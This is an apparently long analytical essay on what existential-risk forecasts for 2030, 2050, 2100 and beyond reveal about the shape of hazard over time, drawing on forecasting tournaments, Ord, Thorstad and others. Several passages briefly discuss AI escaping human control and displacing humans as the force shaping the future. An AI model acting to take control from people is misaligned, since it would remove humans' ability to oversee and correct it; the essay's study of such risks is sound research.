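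In September, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano now thinks there is a "meaningful" chance that people will very soon lose control of AI, with disastrous and permanent results. The statement gives no numerical probability or specific date, so it can't be turned into a hazard rate. Losing control of AI is also a different event from most people dying. The new warning could mean that he expects powerful AI sooner than he did before, thinks it more dangerous, or both.

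## Whether three dates can show rising, falling or stepwise risk

Cumulative probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100 determine three average hazards: one from the day of the forecast to the end of 2030, one for the next 20 years and one for the 50 after that. Any hazard path with those averages gives the same three probabilities, so we can't tell from the answers which path the forecaster has in mind. In statistical terms, the path is not identified. Asking more people the same three questions only gives more precise estimates of the same averages.

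If the average hazard is higher in a later interval than in an earlier one, the hazard can't have fallen throughout, and if the average is lower, the hazard can't have risen throughout.

Most arguments about the future of existential risk concern one of four hazard profiles. A rising hazard never decreases over time, and a falling hazard never increases. A single-peaked hazard rises to a maximum and then declines. A stepwise hazard stays level except at a few dates when it changes abruptly, for example because a dangerous technology arrives or a treaty takes effect. The time of perils, in which risk is high now and later drops permanently to a very low level, can be falling, single-peaked or stepwise, depending on how the danger begins and ends.

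### Six paths behind the same answers

The 2022 superforecasters put extinction from all causes at 0.01% by 2030, 0.3% by 2050 and 1% by 2100. The implied hazards for the periods ending on those dates are 1.2, 14.5 and 14.1 per 100,000 a year, which look like one step up around 2030 followed by level risk. Each path below keeps the hazard at 1.2 until the end of 2030, which matches the 0.01% forecast.

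| Path after 2030 | Hazard, per 100,000 per year | By 2040 | By 2050 | By 2075 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 14 throughout | 0.15% | 0.29% | 0.64% | 0.99% |
| Burst | 58 from 2041 to 2045, zero in the rest of 2031–2050, then 14.1 | 0.01% | 0.30% | 0.65% | 1.00% |
| Single peak | climbs evenly from 1.2 to 27.8 at the end of 2050, then falls evenly to 0.4 | 0.09% | 0.30% | 0.82% | 1.00% |
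| Late drop | 14.5 to 2050, 17.6 to 2090, then zero | 0.16% | 0.30% | 0.74% | 1.00% |
| Steady rise | climbs evenly from 10 to 30 | 0.12% | 0.27% | 0.75% | 1.40% |
| Steady fall | falls evenly from 18 to zero | 0.18% | 0.32% | 0.56% | 0.64% |

The burst, the single peak and the late drop match the superforecasters' medians exactly, and the level path matches them after slight rounding. The steady rise and the steady fall match only if "1%" is a figure rounded to the nearest whole percentage. At the end of 2100, the hazards on the six paths range from zero to 30 per 100,000, and the three answers give no reason to prefer one path over another.

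The whole 0.29% risk between 2030 and 2050 could even fall in one week in 2040, if humanity took a dangerous step that week. The average hazard over an interval sets a minimum for the highest hazard within it, but no maximum.

The forecasts for the three dates do rule out some hazard paths. A constant hazard from October 2022 that gave a cumulative risk of 1% by 2100 would give 0.1% by 2030, ten times the superforecasters' median. A hazard that fell from the start and gave the same risk by 2100 would give even more by 2030.

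### What rounding does to a trend

The hazard after 2050 depends on the difference between two rounded forecasts. If the superforecasters' 0.3% by 2050 could be anything from 0.25% to 0.35%, and their 1% by 2100 anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, the hazard is between 12 and 17 per 100,000 a year before 2050 and between 3 and 25 after it. Their answers are therefore compatible with an annual risk that falls by more than four-fifths after 2050 and with one that doubles.

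That range may be too wide, since a group that can answer 0.3% can also answer 0.6%. If 1% means 0.95% to 1.05%, the ratio runs from 0.71 to 1.34, and the direction of the change is still unknown. Sampling error in the median adds uncertainty, as the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' 1% is about twice the lower end.

The next table applies the same test to other forecasts from the tournament. Each cell gives the later hazard divided by the earlier one, with brackets showing the range of ratios possible if rounding changed each median by up to half a unit in its last published digit.

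| Forecast | Change at 2030 | Change at 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, extinction from all causes | 12 (6 to 28) | 0.97 (0.18 to 2.1) |
| Superforecasters, extinction from AI | 122 (68 to 286) | 4.7 (3.9 to 5.8) |
| AI experts, extinction from AI | 22 (17 to 31) | 0.71 (0.48 to 0.97) |
| Superforecasters, nuclear catastrophe | 1.10 (0.96 to 1.27) | 0.66 (0.49 to 0.86) |

The rise in AI extinction risk after 2030 is much too large for rounding to explain, for both the AI experts and the superforecasters. So is the superforecasters' further rise after 2050. The AI experts' fall after 2050 is only just too large for rounding to explain. For nuclear risk, the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts imply a level risk before 2050, but rounding could hide a small rise or fall.

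Rounding is often the smallest error, though. Answers for 2030 are so scattered that a few people joining or leaving a group could move its median tenfold. For superforecasters on AI extinction, the rise in risk would disappear if the 2030 median were 0.0087% instead of 0.0001%, or 87 times as high. The median would have to be 16 times as high for AI experts, and about nine times as high for superforecasters on all causes. A tenfold error would therefore erase the superforecasters' rise in total risk but leave both groups' rise in AI risk.

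The superforecasters' fall in nuclear risk after 2050 survives rounding, but insensitivity to the length of the period could still account for it.

Even a difference between periods that survives every test is only a difference in average hazard, so it doesn't show when the hazard changes. The superforecasters' AI answers imply a much higher average hazard in 2031–2050 than before. The hazard could still stay near zero until 2045 and then jump, although a chart of three bars would suggest a rise at 2030.

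### Reading a time of perils from three dates

An influential policy argument depends on this kind of reading. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2023) asks whether speeding up science is good for the world if it also brings forward the day when small groups can engineer deadly viruses. In the model, annual risk jumps on that day, and Clancy calls the years that follow the time of perils, referring only to biological danger. An extra year's worth of science makes people richer and healthier but also adds a year to the time humanity spends after the jump, so the answer depends on the size of the jump.

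To check whether forecasters expect such a step, Clancy calculated annual risks from the tournament's median forecasts for a pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. The rates below use the interval-hazard formula, with time counted from 31 October 2022.

| Pathogen | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Hazard to 2030, per 100,000 per year | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
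| Engineered | Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% | 31 | 63 | 51 |
| Engineered | Biosecurity experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% | 150 | 356 | 50 |
| Not engineered | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% | 61 | 60 | 40 |
| Not engineered | Biosecurity experts | 1% | 5% | 8.14% | 123 | 206 | 67 |

Clancy's rates after 2030 are the same, apart from rounding. Before 2030 they are higher, at 40, 180, 70 and 140 per 100,000, and all four match an interval of seven years. The questions run to the end of 2030, which was more than eight years away when the tournament closed. Using eight years changes one of the findings. Clancy reports that superforecasters expect the risk from non-engineered pathogens to fall by about 15% after 2030 and the risk from engineered ones to rise by 50%. With the full eight years, the first risk is flat and the second doubles. This slightly strengthens the case for a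 step in engineered risk, but the reported fall in non-engineered risk is weak evidence of a trend because it disappears when the interval is one year longer.

Most of the changes are much smaller than the standard deviation of the median beliefs, so Clancy calls them weak evidence and accepts that the forecasters may not foresee a time of perils.

The hazard rate implied by the biosecurity experts' forecasts for engineered pathogens is the exception. It more than doubles after 2030, then falls by about six-sevenths after 2050. For the hazard to stay level after 2050, the experts would have had to answer 23% for 2100, not 10.25%. Even if they had been as insensitive to the length of the period as the superforecasters in the Assad experiment, a constant risk would have led them to answer about 16.5%. So the 14 experts, at least judging by their medians, seem to expect the risk to peak somewhere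 between 2030 and 2050.

The medians can't show whether that peak is a plateau with a jump at each end, a gradual hump or a few years of very high risk, and the difference matters for Clancy's question. If the danger starts with a jump and never ends, faster science only adds years of exposure. If science also ends the danger, by producing better vaccines or detection, faster science could shorten the perilous period, a possibility Clancy discusses under "Racing to safety". Choosing between these cases requires knowing when the risk falls and whether progress in biology makes it fall. The three dates place the fall only somewhere around the middle of the century.

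### When the model supplies the shape

Medical statisticians meet the same difficulty when a trial ends before most of the patients have died. Health services need the average survival time to decide whether a drug is worth its price, so statisticians have to extend the hazard past the end of the data. *Diffusion piecewise exponential models for survival extrapolation using Piecewise Deterministic Monte Carlo* (Hardcastle, Livingstone and Baio, 2025) reports that 56% of cancer appraisals since 2018 by NICE, which assesses treatments for England's health service, used data from such trials. If the model is flexible enough, the data determine the hazard during the trial, but after that the hazard depends on the model and the analyst's prior beliefs.

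One common method assumes the hazard is constant between break points, as the interval-hazard formula does. Analysts usually choose the break points in advance, either at regular intervals or so that each interval contains about the same number of observed deaths, and the resulting curve depends on that choice. In the tournament, the break points were the dates in the questions, so a chart of the results will show steps at 2030 and 2050 whether or not any forecaster believes the risk changes in steps.

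Hardcastle and colleagues let the number and position of the break points vary at random, and they include experts' stated beliefs about the long-run hazard explicitly in the model. They warn that extrapolating a standard two-parameter curve understates the uncertainty, because it assumes that the curve has the right form, which nobody can test. A similar model could smooth the extinction forecasts, but it would give little weight to a five-year burst of risk if its prior favoured gradual change. That may well be sensible, but the preference would come from the analyst. In one of their cancer datasets, about 90% of the survival times run past the end of observation, compared with 100% for human extinction.

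In a 2026 paper, Sepulveda-Jimenez shows how much the choice of shape can matter. The paper asks for the probability that civilisation suffers an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years, and describes the question as deliberately ill-posed. It compares three structures for the hazard:

- a time-of-perils model;
- a Markov chain, in which civilisation moves at random between a set of states while several causes compete to bring about its collapse;
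- a causal model, in which the hazard depends on how humanity's capabilities and its governance develop.

The Bayesian calculation starts from a prior distribution over the unknown rates and updates it with the XPT forecasts of extinction by 2100. The prior links the rates through one common factor, so if one is higher than expected, the others probably are too. The rate for natural causes comes from the bound that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from humanity's long survival, and Sepulveda-Jimenez regards it as the only rate that evidence determines precisely. The model treats each group's forecast as a noisy measurement and lets the groups differ while using each forecast to inform the estimates for the other groups.

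The median probability of collapse within 1,000 years ranges from about 0.01 to 0.49, depending on the model structure. At a constant annual risk, these probabilities correspond to about 1 and 67 in 100,000 a year. Estimates vary more between structures than within any one of them, so Sepulveda-Jimenez concludes that a single figure for long-range existential risk mostly reflects the modeller's assumptions.

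Part of the problem is that the forecasters gave probabilities of extinction, while the model concerns unrecoverable collapse, which could leave survivors. The parameter κ links the two and is the share of collapses that end in extinction. A 1% forecast of extinction fits a 2% chance of collapse if κ is one half, or a 10% chance if κ is one tenth. The forecasts constrain only the product of κ and the probability of collapse, so the posterior for κ is about the same as the prior. Asking the same people about collapse would change this, but collecting more forecasts of extinction would not.

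The conclusion about assumptions is right for a span of 1,000 years, but the design made it almost inevitable. The model uses only the forecasts for 2100, which cover less than a tenth of the period and give one average per group, so they couldn't have favoured one shape of risk over time over another. Adding the forecasts for 2030 and 2050 would at least have penalised any structure that puts most of the century's risk before 2030. Participants in the tournament also read one another's forecasts, so the forecasts are poor substitutes for independent measurements.

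The range from 0.01 to 0.49 also mixes differences in structure with differences in the world described. The lowest figure carries the label "post-alignment", which suggests it assumes people have already solved the problem of making AI follow human intentions. If so, someone could accept both numbers without contradiction, and the spread among structures that describe the same world may be smaller. The choice of structure matters much less before 2100, because the forecasts constrain the total risk for that period, whatever path leads to it.

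### Questions that would show the path

Organisers can ask better questions, and each kind would separate different profiles.

The easiest improvement is to ask for forecasts at more dates. A forecast for 2040 would distinguish a burst of risk in 2041–2045, which implies 0.01% by 2040, from a level hazard, which implies 0.15%. A forecast for 2075 would distinguish a mid-century peak (0.82%) from a level path (0.64%), but only if forecasters gave answers to the nearest tenth of a percentage point or finer. Each added date gives only one more average hazard, and splitting the century into many periods may raise the total risk forecast.

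Giving different people different dates could also test whether the steps come from the questionnaire. Half of a group could forecast extinction by 2030 and the other half by 2035. If the superforecasters expect the risk to step up to 14.5 per 100,000 a year at the end of 2030, the second half should answer about 0.08%. If people write a tiny number for whichever date comes first, both halves should answer about 0.01%, and the step will move to 2035.

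Organisers could ask forecasters directly for the forward probability, which is the chance of extinction by the end of 2100 if humanity reaches the end of 2050. The superforecasters' medians imply 0.7%. An answer of 0.7%, correct to the nearest tenth, would put the later hazard between 13 and 15 per 100,000 a year, compared with 3 to 25 from subtracting the published medians. Most of that gain comes from the extra digit, since reporting the 2100 median as 1.0% instead of 1% would narrow the range to between 12 and 16. The greater benefit is that forecasters would have to think about the later period by itself, which should reduce the tendency to nudge the 2050 figure upwards. Because the 2050 and 2100 forecasts already imply a forward probability, organisers could also check it against the direct answer and ask again if the two conflicted.

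As with a mixture of constant risks, a low answer to a forward question could mean that the world will become safer or that it was safe all along. To separate the two, the organisers could also ask whether the risk per year would be lower in 2060 than in 2040 because something had changed, and if so, what.

People find it hard to choose between 0.001% and 0.01%, but they can say which decade worries them most. Researchers could therefore ask which decade before 2100 is the riskiest, given that humanity reaches it. The options would need to include "none", because no decade stands out on the level path. The answer is the 2050s on the single-peak path and the 2040s on the burst path. Researchers could then ask what share of the century's risk falls in the chosen decade, which would show how high the peak is. The 2040s hold 29% of the risk on the burst path and 14% on the level path.

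Forecasters can also avoid tiny numbers by giving the chance of an event separately from its timing. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey asks for the chance of AGI before 2100 separately from its likely dates, and the same format would work for extinction or catastrophe. Given extinction by 2100, the cumulative probability reaches 50% in 2058 and 75% in 2071 on the single-peak path, and in 2065 and 2083 on the level path. Two forecasters whose total probabilities differ a thousandfold could still give the same dates, which would show an analyst that they agree on timing. The dates also give a rough outline of the whole distribution without anyone having to draw a curve.

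These questions all work better if the same people answer them more than once. Repeating a question after a few weeks, before any relevant news, would measure how much a person's answers vary, and a difference smaller than that is too small to show a trend. Repeating it after several years would show whether people had expected the risk to change or had changed their minds. The superforecasters' 2022 medians imply a 0.29% chance of extinction between 2030 and 2050 if humanity survives to 2030. If the same people gave 0.3% for 2050 at the start of 2031, they would be keeping to the rise they forecast in 2022. If they gave 2%, most of the rise in their forecasts would come from news.

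*Introducing LEAP* describes a panel meant to run for three years, which is long enough for the first of these tests but not the second. The main difficulty is keeping participants, since 51% of the experts dropped out of the 2022 tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the least worried members leave, the panel will seem to grow more worried even if nobody's view has changed.

In the most ambitious design, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions that will resolve by dates such as 2030, 2050 or 2070. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event, and the probability of extinction if it happened and if it did not. From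 these estimates, the researchers calculated each question's value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects to learn about extinction from the answer. A question about a dramatic event scores low if the event is very unlikely.

Conditional forecasts can reveal steps in risk that an overall forecast hides. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance of some alarming AI incident by 2030. If it happens, the forecaster would put extinction by 2050 at 2%, and if it doesn't, at 0.1%. The overall forecast is 0.29%, the same as on the level path. But this forecaster expects a large step in risk if the incident happens and very little risk otherwise, and will know by 2031 which case applies. If a survey collects only overall forecasts, this forecaster's answer looks the same as that of someone who expects a moderate risk whatever happens.

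Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting websites. For questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant. The most informative question was whether AI will have caused large-scale deaths by 2050 without an effective response. It provided only 6.3% of the maximum possible information, compared with 0.28% for the best question from the websites.

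The method is labour-intensive, requiring more than 20 long interviews, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that quick judgements by eight people about remote possibilities are a weak basis for conclusions. The experts they interviewed were also all very worried about AI, and the superforecasters relatively sceptical, so the study can't separate the effects of expertise and opinion. Every conditional forecast concerned extinction by 2100, which leaves the path of risk unclear. If an incident in 2030 doubled the forecast for 2100, the added danger might come in the next five years or in the 2080s. Asking for a conditional forecast for 2050 as well would distinguish these cases and would add only one question per event.

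## Forecasts that reach past 2100

Whether humanity is in a time of perils depends mainly on the level of risk after 2100, but most surveys stop at that year. Suppose two people put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1 in 6 and give identical answers to every question in the 2022 tournament. One might expect the same risk in every later century, so humanity would last about six centuries on average. The other might expect almost no risk after 2100, so humanity could last for millions of years.

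A hazard that falls before 2100 doesn't show whether the hypothesis is true either. Forecasts by the tournament's AI experts imply that the hazard of extinction from AI drops to 39 per 100,000 a year after 2050. If it stayed there, the risk would be 3.8% per century, much too high for the safe period that the hypothesis predicts.

### How far the risk has to fall

The astronomer Carl Sagan described civilisations that invent technologies powerful enough to destroy them. Some learn to limit those technologies and survive, and others perish. Thorstad turns this into the hypothesis that existential risk stays high for several centuries and then, if humanity survives, drops to a low level.

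Thorstad then works out what the hypothesis must say for work on existential risk to be overwhelmingly valuable. Suppose every century has the same value, v, and the risk never changes. An action that cuts this century's risk by a tenth is then worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. Now suppose that the risk is r per century for N centuries and a much lower r′ in every century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth:

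f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V

Here V is the value of the safe future, v × (1 − r′)/r′. The left-hand term is the gain during the perilous period and cannot exceed one century's value. Any large gain comes almost entirely from the other term, which shrinks quickly as the perilous period gets longer and grows as the later risk gets smaller. The table gives Thorstad's results, in centuries, for a 10% cut when the perilous risk is 20% per century, or 223 per 100,000 a year.

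| Risk per century after the peril | As a hazard, per 100,000 per year | Peril lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Thorstad writes that the action is worth 160 centuries at a later risk of 0.1%, but the formula gives 16 centuries at that risk and 160 at 0.01%. Ord estimates the risk from all natural causes together at 0.01%, so the largest values in the table require human-made risk to disappear almost completely.

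The fall in risk also has to last. If the safe period ended after ten centuries, the same action would be worth about 0.2 centuries, even if the period of peril lasted two centuries and the safe period carried no risk.

### Why the risk might fall, and why it might not

Pessimists usually think the risk is high because people have invented very destructive technologies. Future technologies will probably be even more powerful, so this reasoning suggests that the risk will rise unless something else lowers it.

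Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. One form of wisdom would be unity, since a country that protects everyone gains only a share of the benefit. Thorstad notes that many countries contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting them would make existential risk at most twenty times as important to them. Ord estimates that Britain, with about 1% of the world's people, undervalues this protection by a factor of 100. Cutting risk from 20% per century to 0.1% takes a 200-fold reduction. These increases in concern are only loosely comparable with that reduction, because nobody knows how much risk a twentyfold increase in concern would remove.

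Thorstad thinks the best argument for the hypothesis is an economic one by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend a growing share of their income on safety. In his model, risk rises at first and then falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that consumption drives the risk in this model, while the risks that most worry pessimists, AI and engineered pathogens, come from advances in technology. The result also assumes that societies allocate resources optimally, though each country would rather leave the expense of safety to others.

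Safety research can itself be dangerous. Thorstad's example is technology for deflecting asteroids, which someone could also use to steer one towards Earth.

Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but natural causes contribute only 1 in 10,000 to Ord's 1 in 6 estimate of total existential risk. Thorstad leaves aside the argument that advanced AI could end the danger by putting a single entity able to manage it in control of civilisation. This is a large omission because AI accounts for much of the risk in the forecasts.

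Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he was optimistic because moral concerns can spread within a generation, as concern for animals and the environment did. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, objected that factory farming and climate change had kept getting worse even as more people cared about them. Ord answered that nearly every English-speaking country had an environment minister within ten years of the start of the environmental movement. These examples show that governments can take up a new cause quickly, but for a time of perils to end, they would also have to succeed at it and keep succeeding.

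### Ord's estimates for this century and for all time

Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 1 in 6 over the next hundred years and about 1 in 2 over humanity's whole future. These estimates are consistent only if the hazard falls, because at a constant 1 in 6 per century the cumulative chance would reach 1 in 2 after 3.8 centuries and keep rising towards certainty.

Aird quotes the 1 in 2 as the chance that humanity "avoids every existential catastrophe and eventually fulfils its potential". The other half therefore includes futures in which humanity survives but falls far short of its potential, so the total risk of catastrophe is at most 50%. If it is 50%, the risk left after the first century is 40%, since 0.5 divided by the 5/6 chance of avoiding catastrophe in that century is 0.6. If humanity survives without fulfilling its potential in a tenth of all futures, the later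 risk is 28%.

Even a total risk of 40% averages only about 1 in 2 million per century over 100 million years, roughly 200 times lower than Ord's estimate for natural causes. If fulfilling humanity's potential takes that long, people would also have to reduce natural risk to keep the total at 40%, for example by settling other planets.

Several paths start at a risk of 1 in 6 and have a total risk of 1 in 2. The table shows four invented examples, with the risk in each century given survival until then.

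| Path | 1st century | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate drop, then constant for 100 million years | 16.7% | 0.00005% | 0.00005% | 0.00005% | 0.00005% | 0.00005% |
| Constant for 3.8 centuries, then zero | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 13.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Hazard 26% lower each century | 16.7% | 12.6% | 9.4% | 7.0% | 5.2% | 1.2% |
| Even odds of 1 in 3 per century for ever or no risk at all | 16.7% | 13.3% | 10.3% | 7.6% | 5.5% | 0.8% |

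In the last row, the world never becomes safer. The risk is either 1 in 3 per century forever or zero forever, and the estimated risk falls because the longer humanity survives, the more likely it is that the risk is zero. The same happens with any mixture of constant risks. Ord's two estimates therefore imply that the hazard he expects falls over time, but someone could give the same estimates without believing in a time of perils. Ord does believe in one, and told Wiblin and colleagues that the dangerous period can last only "a handful of centuries". That fits the path with 3.8 dangerous centuries best.

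Ord puts the risk this century at 1 in 6, assuming that people will respond to the danger. If they went on mostly ignoring it, Ord would put the risk at about 1 in 3. At a constant 1 in 3 per century, the cumulative risk would reach 1 in 2 in 1.7 centuries. Ord also dates a catastrophe to the moment when humanity can no longer prevent it. If warming passed a point of no return in 2090 and civilisation collapsed in 2250, Ord would count the catastrophe towards this century. The XPT counts deaths, so it would place the same disaster after 2100.

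Ord's view of AI explains part of the fall in the hazard rate. His estimate of a 1 in 10 risk from AI this century combines a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity and a 20% chance that they then lose control of their future. If such AI is certain to arrive eventually and is equally dangerous whenever it does, later arrivals add at most another 10 percentage points. Ord's estimates of total risk for this century and for all time leave 33 points for everything that goes wrong later. In that case, more than two-thirds of those points must come from other dangers, from AI that has become more dangerous, or from futures that fall short of humanity's potential without any catastrophe.

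### The XPT's forecasts for 2200

The XPT stopped at 2100, but a later survey of its participants extended to 2200. Hadshar reports their median estimates of the chance of extinction, first assuming that AGI arises by 2070 and then assuming that "transformative AI" does. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound change. It counted transformative AI as having arrived once the world's output in a single year exceeded its previous record by more than 15%.

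The table gives hazards per 100,000 per year. The rate before 2100 depends on when the danger starts, so the table gives it twice, once with the risk spread over the whole period from October 2022 and once with it confined to the 30 years after 2070.

| Assumption | Forecasters | By 2100 | By 2200 | Hazard to 2100, from 2022 | Hazard to 2100, from 2070 | 2100–2200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | Superforecasters | 1% | 3% | 13 | 34 | 20 |
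| AGI by 2070 | AI experts | 6% | 7% | 79 | 206 | 11 |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | Superforecasters | 1% | 3% | 13 | 34 | 20 |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | AI experts | 3% | 5% | 39 | 102 | 21 |

The experts' hazard falls after 2100 whether the danger starts in 2022 or 2070. The superforecasters' hazard rises if the danger starts in 2022 and falls if it starts in 2070. It would stay level if the danger started in about 2051, which is a plausible date for AGI in a scenario where AGI must arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' medians therefore don't show whether they expect the risk to rise or fall.

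Insensitivity to the length of the period could explain some of the fall in the experts' hazard rate, but probably not all of it. With a constant risk from 2022, they would have answered 13% for 2200. If they had been as insensitive as the superforecasters in the Assad experiment, they would have answered about 11%, but they answered 7%. Rounding can't explain the fall either. If the true medians were 5.5% for 2100 and 7.5% for 2200, the hazard would still drop from 72 to 21 per 100,000 per year.

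The fall in risk that the experts forecast is still too small to make the future very long. Their answers for AGI imply a risk of about 1% in the century after 2100. If the risk stayed at 1% per century, a 10% cut in the risk they forecast before 2100 would be worth only about 0.6 of a century in Thorstad's model. The strongest claims about the time of perils require the risk to keep falling after 2200.

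The question was also loosely worded. Hadshar's table lists the event as extinction from AI, but the quoted question is only about "the probability of human extinction". In the tournament, superforecasters had put extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%, with no assumption about AGI. If they took the later question literally, their answer implies that AGI adds nothing to the danger. Most of them probably had AI in mind, since their answer is more than four times the 0.225% that the same group gave for extinction from AI without any assumption about AGI.

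The superforecasters' answers passed the earlier coherence check. The experts' answers did less well, because their unconditional risk of 2% allows at most a one in three chance of AGI by 2070, although their median date for advanced AI was 2046. The conflict is smaller for transformative AI, where their conditional risk of 3% allows up to a two in three chance that it arrives by 2070.

These limits matter for the path after 2100, because the conditional forecasts cover only futures with AGI by 2070. Suppose the experts give such futures a one in three chance, the most their answers allow, and expect AGI between 2070 and 2200 in all other futures. If late AGI also carries a 6% risk, and nearly all of that risk falls after 2100, their overall hazard would rise from 26 per 100,000 a year before 2100 to about 45 afterwards. The experts could therefore expect the danger to fade soon after AGI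 arrives and still think the next century riskier than this one. Nobody asked them for an unconditional forecast for 2200, which would have shown whether they do.

### AI risk over the next thousand years

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the forecasts that reach furthest. They come from an adversarial collaboration in which people concerned about AI risk and sceptics worked together to find out why they disagreed. The participants read, made forecasts and held discussions over eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by members of the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

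The sceptics' final forecast of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%. Their forecasts of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 30% and 40%. The institute interprets this as evidence that the groups disagree more about when AI will do great harm than about whether it will.

However, the thousand-year question covers more than existential catastrophe, which this study defines as extinction, or a collapse in which the world's population stays below a million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. The question also includes AI halving the population or pushing the average score people give their own lives below 4 out of 10, and humanity could recover from either of those.

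A separate survey in the report asked about the broader set of harms for several periods, so its questions differ only in the period they cover. The hazard calculations treat each answer as a share of the total probability as of May 2023.

| Period | Concerned group | Sceptics | Concerned group's hazard, per 100,000 per year | Sceptics' hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 562 | 103 |
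| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% | 47 | 139 |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% | 2 | 35 |
| None of these harms by 3023 | 60% | 70% | | |

The concerned group's probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 is 167 times the sceptics'. For the broader harms, the ratio is 4.6 by 2100 and 1.3 by 3023, so most of the fall in the ratio comes from widening the event. The gap in percentage points narrows only with the longer period. It rises from 20 to 27 points when the event widens, then falls to 10 when the horizon moves to 3023.

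The sceptics' 7.6% mostly covers outcomes other than extinction. Their median forecasts for extinction by 2100 through human misuse of AI, deliberate action by AI and accident add up to 0.06%, less than a hundredth of the 7.6%. The sceptics give a 4% chance that misuse of AI causes a severe fall in wellbeing by 2100, and the concerned group gives 2%.

Rosenberg and colleagues describe the sceptics as spreading their probability more evenly over the millennium, but the sceptics' hazard rises by about a third after 2100 and falls by three-quarters after 2200. Their answers for the three periods add up to 39.6%, although their 70% chance of no such harm leaves only 30%, because medians need not add up to 100%. Scaling the three answers down so that they total 30% lowers every hazard but leaves almost the same rise and fall.

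The concerned group's forecast looks much more like a time of perils. Its hazard falls twelvefold after 2100 and more than twentyfold again after 2200, to about 0.2% per century, which is between the 0.1% and 1% rows of Thorstad's table. But the forecast covers only risk from AI and includes harms that humanity could survive, so it doesn't show what these participants think existential risk from all causes will be after 2200.

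Sceptics and concerned participants gave similar chances, 90% and 88%, that by 2100 AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. They disagree about when AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date is 2045, and the sceptics' is 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

Sceptics argued that important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that companies and governments might not use powerful AI widely even if they had it. One sceptic, quoted under the name James, said their view of the risk would be "substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. So if danger follows the arrival of powerful AI, as in the arrival-and-danger model, these sceptics would expect the danger to begin centuries later than the concerned group does.

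The sceptics' date of 2450 also casts doubt on whether their hazard falls after 2200. Their 35 per 100,000 a year is an average over 823 years. If all 20 percentage points of risk came between 2400 and 2500, the hazard would then be about 286 per 100,000 a year, double its level in the 22nd century. The sceptics may also expect a time of perils, with the highest risk four centuries from now.

### How much weight these forecasts can bear

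Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over 80 years, let alone a thousand. Hadshar warns that researchers have little evidence on how accurate long-range forecasts are and have never tested superforecasters over such periods. Rosenberg and colleagues report that many participants in both groups stressed that they were not claiming to predict distant events with confidence.

The forecasters also put less work into these answers than into the main ones. The XPT's 2200 figures come from a follow-up survey that did not include the tournament's four rounds of forecasting and argument. Forecasters in the 2023 study spent most of their time on questions that would resolve by 2030, and the organisers added the thousand-year survey after a participant suggested it.

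With so little evidence, the answers depend heavily on people's starting assumptions. Ord discussed this problem with Wiblin and colleagues in a debate about whether this century is the most important in history. Will MacAskill had argued that if humanity might last a million centuries, the starting probability that the most important one is now should be tiny, perhaps one in a million. The same argument counts against a short time of perils, which would make this century unusually important.

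Ord replied that some events, such as extinction or reaching lasting safety, can happen only once and prevent later centuries from being the most important, so the most important century is more likely to come early than late. About 5% of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which led Ord to put the chance that it is this century closer to 1 in 20. Someone who gave 90% weight to MacAskill's reasoning and 10% to Ord's would still get about 1 in 200.

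Ord accepts a serious objection to this reply. The same reasoning, applied to the past, makes it almost certain that the most important time has already passed, which he doesn't believe. In most sciences, the starting assumption stops mattering once there is enough data. Ord points out that this can't happen with existential catastrophes, because nobody can observe one and then carry on collecting data.

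The forecasts for 2200 and 3023 are therefore better evidence of what people believe than of what will happen. They show fairly clearly that the XPT's AI experts and the concerned group expect most of the danger to come soon after advanced AI and then fade. Both sets of forecasts are several years old. If the forecasters now expect advanced AI sooner, some of the risk they placed after 2100 would move to before 2100.

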